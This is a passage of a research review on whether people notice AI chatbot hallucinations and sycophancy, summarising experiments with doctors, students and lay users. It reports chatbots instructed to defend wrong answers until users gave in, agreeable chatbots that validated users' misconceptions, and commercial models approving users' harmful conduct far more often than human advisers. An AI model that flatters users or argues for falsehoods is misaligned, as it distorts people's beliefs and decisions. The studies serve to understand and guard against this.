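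Shaw and Nave tested rewards and feedback only together, so their experiment can't show which of them helped. This matters because real users often have something at stake but rarely learn within seconds that an answer was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) casts some doubt on whether rewards alone help. It reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy.

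### Overestimating one's own work

People who overestimate how well they are doing with a chatbot have little reason to check its answers. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message about each. On average, participants got 13.0 questions right but believed they had got 16.5 right. A large group in an earlier study, who worked without AI, averaged 9.5.

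Most participants did little checking. Fernandes and colleagues classed 59% as relying heavily on the chatbot, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer without looking into it further. On average, participants scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone, so they lost at least as many points elsewhere as they gained by correcting its answers.

In the second experiment of the research that Aalto University announced as *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people overestimated their scores by nearly four questions with or without AI. Both groups were promised extra money for judging their own scores accurately. People with AI scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1, while people without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. AI raised scores and guesses by about the same amount, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that AI makes people overconfident.

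People in the two groups were also about equally good at telling which of their own answers were right. If you took one right and one wrong answer from a typical participant, there was about a 62% chance that they had been more confident in the right one, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI users were more confident in their answers, whether right or wrong. They rated their confidence in their wrong answers at 83 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for people working alone.

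Other research does find that AI worsens self-knowledge. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help with memory and judgment. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among those who had no help. The effect may depend on the task, or on how much of the work people hand over to AI.

In both of Fernandes and colleagues' experiments, participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was only about 0.2, and because participants rated their own knowledge, those who overrated their logic may have overrated their grasp of AI too. Still, if understanding AI made people more careful with it, one would expect the opposite result.

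### Doctors who had trained to use AI

A stronger test is to give bad advice to experts who have been trained in the limits of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

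Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Those scores are averages over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases would be about 28 points, close to the estimate from Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

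Flawed AI advice still affected the doctors in the trial after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. It also didn't include doctors working without AI, so we don't know whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

An earlier experiment compared the same radiologists with and without wrong advice, and also tested whether experience helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists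 still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomized 50 doctors to work with or without a language model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors in Pakistan, by contrast, accepted some bad advice. Doctors in both trials may have had trouble telling which answers deserved trust, though a general lack of trust could also explain the first result and a general excess could explain the second.

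### From professionals to ordinary users

There are reasons to expect ordinary users to do worse than professionals. A doctor can compare a flawed recommendation with years of training, and a pilot can check other instruments. Someone who asks a chatbot about tenancy law often has neither relevant training nor another source to check. The radiologists' results support this expectation, since the least experienced were the most easily misled. Logg and colleagues likewise found that laypeople gave an algorithm's advice more weight than professional forecasters did, although in that study the advice was good and the professionals lost accuracy by discounting it.

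*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) studied medical students who had not yet begun clinical training and were in that respect closer to laypeople. AI helped students most when their own diagnoses were weakest, but they did not reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful influence. People who know little about a subject therefore have the most to gain from a chatbot's advice, but may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

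Ordinary life is easier than the experiments in some ways. A person chatting at home doesn't have to track a target with a joystick, and attention to competing tasks was central to the older findings on complacency. People at home can also take an hour to look something up, ask a friend, or decline to use AI at all, as many participants in the puzzle experiments effectively did. But Shaw and Nave's participants had no competing task, and giving them unlimited time did not make them noticeably more selective.

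The experiments also used unrealistically high error rates. The chatbot was wrong on half of the puzzles and, where the Pakistani study used flawed advice, on half of the cases. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms. Real systems are usually much more reliable, so following their advice is more often the right choice. But users also get less practice at catching errors, and the 1993 monitoring experiment suggests that people watch a consistently reliable system less closely.

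Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot before seeing patients. If those doctors had copied its assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of doctors without it. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. But the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's assessments, so the trial can't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong one.

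These experiments also use answers that are either right or wrong, so they are a better guide to how people handle hallucinations than to how they handle flattery.

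## Whether users notice hallucinations

To catch a false answer, a user usually has to suspect it and then check it. Experiments seldom measure either step directly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people working with AI. All 18 examine whether people relied on the AI, but only six examine whether they checked its answers, and only two whether they were suspicious. Reliance is an imperfect measure of whether people notice errors, because someone can reject a false answer without having found the error.

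Blanchard and colleagues also note that people in cooperative conversation rarely stop to judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. Asking participants to rate accuracy or giving them a flag button provides that prompt, and probably makes them look more alert than they are in everyday use.

### Judging answers on request

Even with the prompt, people find small errors hard to spot. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), Nahar, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 write correct, slightly false and badly false answers to 54 general questions. Each of 560 Americans saw nine answers, three of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third group ran the search themselves.

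| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly false answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly false answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated slightly false answers only a third of a point below correct ones, and they rated badly false answers in the middle of the scale. Search results roughly doubled the gap between correct and slightly false answers. But people still rated the slightly false ones about 3.4, on the "accurate" side of the midpoint, even though about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer.

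These averages don't show how many people caught the errors. A score of 3.66 could mean that a few people spotted the error and everyone else missed it, or that most people felt mildly doubtful. Participants' confidence in their own ratings shows some sign of doubt. Without search results, it averaged 3.91 out of 5 for correct answers, 3.74 for badly false ones and 3.53 for slightly false ones, which were the answers that fooled them most.

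A language model assigns a probability to the answer it picks, and this is often a better guide to which answers are likely to be wrong than users' own judgment. Researchers can read these probabilities, but users normally can't see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared them with people's estimates of how likely the AI was to be right. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o mini for trivia. Participants read the AI's answer and explanation, then gave their estimate as a percentage.

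The models' own probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. On the exam questions, people also overestimated how often the AI was right. The explanations evidently left out most of the information readers could have gotten from the model's probabilities, and rewording them to match those probabilities narrowed the gap.

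People's suspicions had some value, though. On the exam questions, they could overrule the AI, and they did so in 18% of cases. The AI was right on 39% of those questions, compared with about half overall, so people had picked out some of its weaker answers. But their replacements were right only 33% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which most people lack the knowledge to do better.

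### Meeting errors in the middle of a task

People who are writing or planning something have less reason to think about accuracy. Liu and colleagues gave 77 participants a chatbot built on GPT-4 and 15 minutes for each task. In one task, participants ranked objects by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking and defend it, for instance by claiming that matches were crucial on the moon because oxygen was limited.

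Participants ranked the objects significantly worse with the chatbot than without it. They could not look anything up in either case, so they would have done better relying on their own common sense than on the chatbot's advice.

The other two tasks contained errors that people could have found by reading or searching. A summary of an article on sneezing had 11, such as the claim that a sneeze flushes out cells, where the article had "particles". A plan for a trip to Copenhagen had 20, including wrong admission prices and attractions that were somewhere else. Liu and colleagues published the spread of participants' scores but no average catch rate. They mainly studied how people used the mouse and keyboard, and found five patterns associated with how many errors people kept or how good their ranking was.

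| Behavior | People misled more | People misled less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes editing afterward |
| Reading the task at the start (summary, trip) | Not a pattern in this group | Read it carefully before doing anything else |
| Going back to the chatbot (ranking) | For each object in turn | Read its answer, then finished the ranking alone |
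| Editing (summary) | Moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Not a pattern in this group |

The nine people who hesitated are the most relevant to whether users notice hallucinations. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", which is exactly the problem with the matches. These participants had become suspicious, but they raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made the error, and it had been instructed to defend its answer. One wrote about discussing the disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me."

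The patterns are correlations, and the researchers found them by narrowing 154 clusters of behavior to 18 that stood out. Liu and colleagues also note that a 15-minute limit could make people hurry whether or not they trusted the chatbot.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether people catch more errors when they can search freely. The study had 199 participants and used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, the newest model in any of these experiments. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions and earned a small bonus for accuracy. The chatbot's answer was already on the screen and was right for three questions and wrong for three. A button opened a Google search, and participants could also use any other site or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

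Most participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether participants visited a website, consulted another AI tool or asked the chatbot a further question. If they could tell which answers were false, they would presumably have checked those more often.

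Yazan and colleagues found that people who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to check the answers elsewhere. However, they measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported low trust because they had just checked and found errors.

I roughly estimate from the coefficients of Yazan and colleagues' statistical model that a typical person rejected about 60% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, a d′ of about 0.8.

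Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with better answers, possibly because the researchers chose questions on which websites disagree. People who consulted other AI tools scored higher, but the same person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. The higher scores may therefore reflect the kind of person who compares several AI tools rather than the comparison itself.

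### The cues people go by

A user who doesn't check has only the answer itself to go by. A person's smooth, specific writing is some evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to write that way about a subject you know nothing about. A language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, calls such systems "plausibility engines."

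*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) reports that people's brain recordings differed between the hallucinations they recognized and those they missed. The differences were in responses that researchers associate with attention, understanding meaning and retrieving memories. The paper suggests that people may miss fluent, coherent falsehoods because these don't trigger the mental processes used to check facts. This is an interpretation, because the recordings don't show that fluency caused the misses.

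Detail is no more reliable as a sign of accuracy. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave students a hard quiz with a simulated chatbot that was wrong 30% of the time, using answers prepared with tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. One question asked who designed Hearst Castle. The correct answer named Julia Morgan and described her training in Paris. The false one named Giancarlo Fabbroni, a struggling Italian immigrant who worked on the plans at night and died penniless before the castle was finished. In their standard form, true answers averaged 66 words and false ones 65, so length didn't help students tell them apart. A student who had never heard of Morgan would probably find Fabbroni's life story just as convincing as the true answer.

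In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the AI's explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer above the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time when the AI gave only its answer and its level of confidence.

Even links, which users can follow, are an imperfect cue to whether a chatbot's answer is correct. Yazan and colleagues kept only answers whose links worked, and some of those answers were wrong. One said that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognize themselves in a mirror. Researchers had shown this in bottlenose dolphins five years earlier, but the elephant study became more famous, and several websites call it the first. A user who followed a link could therefore find a page that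 repeated the chatbot's error.

A chatbot's friendly manner can also affect whether people accept its answers. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. These participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as those who used a neutral version. The estimated effect for right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed significance, so the friendly manner probably made people more likely to agree in general. The researchers, however, emphasize that the effect was significant only for wrong answers.

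Pak and colleagues, by contrast, found that students with a polite chatbot were slightly better at detecting hallucinations, and more cautious, than students with a neutral one. The polite chatbot used formal phrases such as "With respect," which may have sounded stilted, and the students learned after every question whether they had been right. The two results don't support any simple rule about tone.

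### Which errors people catch

Nahar and colleagues' ratings show that people catch large errors more often than small ones. Participants who said they enjoyed hard thinking gave badly false answers lower ratings than other participants did, but they were no better at judging slightly false ones. They were also more confident in all their judgments, including those where they had no advantage.

Knowing the subject can help users notice hallucinations. The journalist who doubted ChatGPT's accusation against a radio host was on the board of the foundation involved. But a little knowledge may make people more likely to believe an error. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. Average familiarity was only about 2 on a seven-point scale, so even the people who felt relatively familiar may have known very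 little. For example, someone who vaguely remembers reading about elephants and mirrors might find a wrong answer plausible because it sounds familiar.

Knowledge of AI was more useful. Participants who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "transformer" did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they were no more likely to check. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people were more critical of the information they found. Thinking about the task before asking also seems to help. Several of the less misled participants in Liu and colleagues' study said they had a rough outline or an idea of what they wanted before they used the chatbot's text.

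Some errors are omissions, which leave the reader no false sentence to doubt. Axios reports that AI-written clinical notes often omitted important details, such as how long a patient had had symptoms. A reader has to know what belongs in a note to see that something is missing.

According to Blanchard and colleagues, none of the studies they reviewed compared different kinds of content in the same experiment. Researchers have tested medical answers and trivia separately, so the results can't show whether people are more careful when more is at stake, for example whether they check a drug dose more closely than a film's release date. The review describes one study in which members of the public used AI models to work through ten medical scenarios. They identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. Participants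 didn't use the AI well even on a serious topic, although nobody's health depended on their answers.

### How a false claim loses its source

A user who misses an error at first might still discover it later, but only if they remember which claims came from the chatbot. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered experiments in which people chose a medication after reading standard information and an AI's reply. The replies contained hallucinations of varying severity.

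In the first experiment, with 295 people, stronger hallucinations changed how participants understood one of the risks and how they weighed the drugs' onset and duration. Participants also became more confused about where claims had come from, especially when the AI had invented a causal mechanism. In the second experiment, 242 people talked through their decisions aloud. Those who had seen stronger hallucinations used more of the false material in their reasoning, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original information. When they recalled the conversation later, they were worse at identifying where claims had come from. The effects on what people passed on to others were more limited.

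Stronger hallucinations did more damage here, although Nahar and colleagues found badly false answers easier to spot. The two teams may have meant different things by severity. The tasks also differed. People rating an answer for accuracy look for faults, whereas people choosing a drug want reasons for their choice, which an invented mechanism gives them. Once the mechanism is part of their own explanation, they may stop thinking of it as the chatbot's claim.

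Other experiments suggest that people forget where information came from even when none of it is false. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) found that 101 participants had poor memory for whether an AI or a person had written what they read. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested people's memory of what they had produced with and without AI. After correcting for lucky guesses, it estimated that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognized and 62% of the passages elaborating on them.

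Chatbots can also distort people's memory of facts. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot inserted small falsehoods into conversations. Participants formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. Users who later hear that a chatbot is unreliable may therefore be unable to tell which of their beliefs to doubt.

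### When errors become rare

Like the experiments on reliance, these used unrealistically high error rates. The highest was in Nahar and colleagues' study, where two-thirds of the answers contained errors. Real error rates depend heavily on the questions and the model. Pak and colleagues cite estimates from 2023 and 2024 that range from 8% to 52%, and models have improved since. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use only questions that two chatbots with search had both answered badly, but found current models could answer most of them.

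Some people worry that as models become more reliable, users will find the remaining errors harder to notice. To help test this, suppose a user reads 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, and flags 40% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones. This user's d′ is about 1.0, slightly better than the rough estimate for people who could search. Now suppose a better model gives only ten false answers in 1,000, and the user is just as good at spotting them.

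| In 1,000 answers | 50 are false | 10 are false |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged | 20 | 4 |
| False answers accepted | 30 | 6 |
| True answers flagged by mistake | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 4% |

In this example, the remaining errors are no harder to notice, so the user still catches 40% of them and accepts six false answers, down from 30. But the user's suspicions are right less often. With the better model, the user has to check about 26 flagged answers to find one error, compared with about six with the older model.

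A sensible person might respond by checking less. If the user now flags only 2% of true answers, but can tell true from false as well as before, they will flag about 15% of the false ones and accept eight or nine of the ten errors. The worry is therefore partly right, because users may catch a smaller share of errors when looking for them is no longer worth the effort. Inattention could have the same effect, as with the people in the older experiments who stopped watching reliable machines closely.

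The errors that remain could also be subtler, perhaps like those chatbots made on Yazan and colleagues' replacement questions. The chatbots had trouble with details of wording, such as whether a law had made internet access a "basic human right" or had only given it a legal basis. These errors resemble the slightly false answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment more than the badly false ones. If the user's d′ fell to 0.5 and they still flagged 10% of true answers, they would catch only about two errors in ten.

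A lower error rate can reduce the number of false answers people accept even if they notice none of the remaining errors, though Klein is not comforted by falling error rates and compares the remaining errors to the underwater part of an iceberg. If a user who accepted 30 of 50 false answers switched to a model that gave only ten, they would accept ten at most. The improvement could disappear if people use the better model more. Someone who asked it five times as many questions would get 50 false answers again and, if they caught the same share as before, accept 30 of them. They might also start asking it about things they used to take to a doctor or a lawyer, where a single missed error can do much more harm.

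## Whether users notice flattery and undue agreement

Users can't easily check whether a chatbot's approval of their conduct is deserved, so it matters whether they can recognize flattery themselves. Most research on sycophancy has measured how a chatbot's agreement affects people, and fewer experiments have tested whether people notice it.

### Advice about one's own conduct

Cheng and colleagues first compared how often eleven AI models and human advisers approved of what someone had done or planned to do. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. When the models took a clear position, they approved 47% of the time on average.

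The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or told them they were at fault. The Reddit community had judged the person at fault in all four disputes. Participants then wrote a message to the other person and rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize or make amends. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot approved of users about as often as leading commercial models do.

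The table shows the difference between flattering and critical replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labeled as human or AI | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

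In the first experiment, the percentages imply that people rated how far they were in the right at about 3.3 on average after criticism and 5.4 after flattery. The first group leaned toward admitting fault and the second toward denying it. In the live chats the averages were roughly 4.1 and 5.2. The gap may have been smaller there because people were harder to sway about a quarrel they remembered, or because their own quarrels were less one-sided than those the researchers picked from Reddit. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, so we don't know how many people went on to skip an apology they would otherwise have made.

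Participants showed little sign of marking the flattering replies down. They rated them higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. According to the finding Schneier quotes, they also saw the two kinds of reply as equally neutral, but a later paper on sycophancy, citing the 2025 version of the study, says they rated the flattering models as less biased. On either account, they did not see flattery as more slanted than criticism. However, fairness ratings are only an indirect measure of whether people noticed the flattery, since most people find a verdict fair when they agree with it.

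In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Recognizing the adviser's bias may protect people, but participants may instead have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them. A warm, informal style did not significantly change how much flattery swayed people.

A flattering reply is slanted partly by what it leaves out. In an exploratory analysis for the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user who is already thinking mostly about their own side would have difficulty noticing the omission.

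### Noticing agreement while working

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked people directly whether they had noticed anything. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two programs to repair. Each program trained a model to make predictions, such as whether a person had a high income, and contained four conceptual mistakes. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong with each program, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it with a chatbot's help.

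Each student used two chatbots, one for each program. One chatbot had instructions to support whatever the student believed about the problem, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected misconceptions. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and performed about equally well on questions that contained no misconception.

Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They had noticed some of the difference, since they said that the corrective chatbot offered more alternative ideas and that their program improved more with it.

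In the final interview, the researchers asked students what differences they had noticed, without hinting that there were any. Seven described something like sycophancy, such as a chatbot that reinforced their ideas. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone, and twelve had noticed nothing. Comparing chatbots across two different programs is hard, so more students might have noticed the sycophancy in a fairer test. However, people at home rarely have a second chatbot to compare.

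Some students attributed the difference to themselves. One thought they had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because their questions weren't open-ended enough. Even a student who noticed that one chatbot "just validated my ideas" added that the prompts might have been to blame. This mistake is reasonable because when a chatbot builds on the user's own ideas, its failures look like the user's.

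In the interviews, twelve students described chatbots in everyday life that contradicted themselves to keep agreeing with the user. Four of them had recognized the agreeable chatbot in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve students. Knowing about sycophancy did not appear to make students much better at spotting it, though the sample is tiny. Heavier chatbot use and more knowledge of machine learning also did not predict who noticed.

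Heavier users were no more likely to notice the chatbot's agreeable behavior, but it did less damage to the accuracy of their beliefs about the program. Two of the seven students who did notice the behavior had relied on the chatbot's bad advice. One of them spent several turns trying to run irrelevant code and explained afterward, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

A correction doesn't always work either. One student was convinced that a model with only six inputs couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold for new data). The corrective chatbot rightly said that the model was overfitting, but the student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

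### How people catch it

Some users recognize sycophancy in ordinary use. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how in *AI Sycophancy*, looking for themes in discussions of flattery and agreement on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

The most obvious sign of flattery was stock praise, such as calling a routine question "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Other users tested the chatbot deliberately. One person running a startup proposed intentionally weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others gave the same question to a rival chatbot, or reworded it and saw the answer change to match. One user described a person berating someone else, and ChatGPT said the person had lashed out. When the user then claimed to be that person and to have been perfectly calm, ChatGPT praised the user's composure.

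Apart from spotting stock praise, these methods take deliberate effort, because the user has to know the right answer already or get a second one for comparison. Someone who has just received welcome advice about a marriage has little reason to check it. The forum also can't show how common such checking is, because people who haven't noticed any flattery have no reason to post about it.

People who notice flattery don't always object to it. Noshin and colleagues found that some users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation looked for affirming replies and valued them as emotional support. A warning would add little for these users, though they may still underestimate how much the affirmation shapes their views.

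### Overt praise and quiet agreement

If stock praise is the main clue, users should find undue agreement harder to notice without it. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested this by having 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then switched to arguing only for that opinion with half the participants and kept presenting both sides with the other half. Within each half, the chatbot praised some participants ("That's an excellent point!") and used a neutral, professional tone with the others.

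Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed. One question was whether it was pretending just to please its users. The table uses a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean less suspicion.

| | Praised the user | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted to the user's opinion | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Kept presenting both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Shifting to people's opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic when it praised them, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. With the neutral tone, people also trusted it more because it seemed more authentic. The differences are about a third and a quarter of a standard deviation, and the evidence that praise changed the effect of shifting is only moderately strong (p = 0.033). A replication on another topic would be useful.

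The written comments are consistent with this. Twenty-six people who used the praising, shifting chatbot expressed skepticism, nearly half of that group if the four groups were about the same size. One called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone also noticed the agreement, but he didn't think the chatbot was programmed to agree, and wrote, "I think I was making good points".

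Quiet agreement is hard to recognize as sycophancy because the user may be right. Agreement is sycophantic only if it is unwarranted, so noticing the agreement isn't enough. The user also has to know that the chatbot would have agreed with a worse argument or with the opposite one.

This helps explain why warmth made people suspicious here but didn't weaken the effect of flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Sun and Wang's participants had seen the chatbot start out balanced and then change its position while complimenting them. Cheng and colleagues' participants in the imagined disputes read a single reply, so they had no change of position to notice. If companies try to fix sycophancy by toning down the compliments but the chatbot still agrees too readily, users may lose the clue that made some of them wary.

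Average opinion of self-driving cars barely moved across the whole experiment, and neither kind of agreement changed it much. In an exploratory comparison, 73% of people whose neutral chatbot had shifted toward their view kept or strengthened their original position, against 57% of those whose neutral chatbot had stayed balanced. But when Sun and Wang looked at the average size of the change, the shifting chatbots had slightly smaller effects than the balanced ones, so the results don't clearly show that quiet agreement entrenched anyone's views.

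### How agreement makes people more certain

Stronger evidence of entrenchment comes from experiments in which people discussed divisive political issues with chatbots (Rathje and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). As summarized in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterward, and they judged the sycophantic replies to be of higher quality.

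These effects came from chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the same research. The research therefore provides limited evidence about everyday use, although a standard model may become more agreeable over a long conversation than it is in a brief one.

Batista and Griffiths show that the added certainty doesn't require vanity. A chatbot could mislead even a perfectly rational person in the same way if that person doesn't know how it chooses what to show them.

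Their example is a guessing game in which a hidden rule produced the sequence 2-4-6. Suppose a user thinks a narrow rule ("even numbers that go up by two") and a broad one ("any even numbers") are equally likely, and that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. The user tells the chatbot the narrow guess, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another sequence that fits the hidden rule.

If the chatbot had picked this sequence at random from all those that obey the hidden rule, it would be strong evidence. A sequence that goes up by two would turn up every time under the narrow rule, but only one time in ten under the broad rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two chances:

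odds after = odds before × (chance under the narrow rule / chance under the broad rule) = 1 × (1 / 0.1) = 10

At odds of ten to one, the user is now 91% sure of the narrow rule. A second such sequence raises the odds to a hundred to one, or 99%.

But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it matched the user's guess, it would have offered a sequence like that under either rule. The correct ratio is then 1, and the user should still be at 50%. The user did the arithmetic correctly but treated a hand-picked example as a random one.

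The general argument works the same way. Write h for a possible rule and d₁, d₂ and so on for the examples the user sees after the first one, d₀. The user's belief in each rule after n examples is proportional to

p(h | d₀) × p(d₁ | h) × p(d₂ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h)

This product eventually favors the real rule, or the closest one the user has thought of, if the examples come from the real rule, but it favors the user's own guess if they come from that guess. Batista and Griffiths also prove that if people choose their guesses in proportion to how likely they find them, an exchange with such a chatbot leaves the average belief across many users unchanged. If a fifth of users start with the right rule, about a fifth will end with it, and nearly everyone will be surer of whatever they started with.

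To test this, the researchers had 557 people play the game with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

| How the chatbot chose the next sequence | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
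| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. Those who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, and most of those who didn't find it learned that their first guess was wrong. In the random group, 16% quit before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fit their guess, but this is unlikely to explain the fivefold difference. The difference in how often people found the rule when sequences were chosen to fit their guess and when they were chosen to contradict it was small enough that it could be due to chance. Contradicting a guess shows a person that it is wrong but does not necessarily point to the right one.

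Players in this game could not have protected themselves by checking facts, because the sequence 8-10-12 does obey the rule. Unlike a chatbot that hallucinates, a sycophantic chatbot can mislead people through its choice of statements even when every statement is true.

### When agreeable advice helped

In the guessing game, the chatbot could offer almost nothing except examples. A real chatbot usually has information the user lacks, and it may provide that information even while supporting the user's view. Conlon and Schwardmann tested the combined effect of this information and support in an experiment with 1,510 American adults.

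Each participant made ten decisions, drawn from a set of 30 that economists often study. They might estimate a tax bill or decide how much to save or how much of $3 to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone or talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One resembled an ordinary consumer chatbot, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

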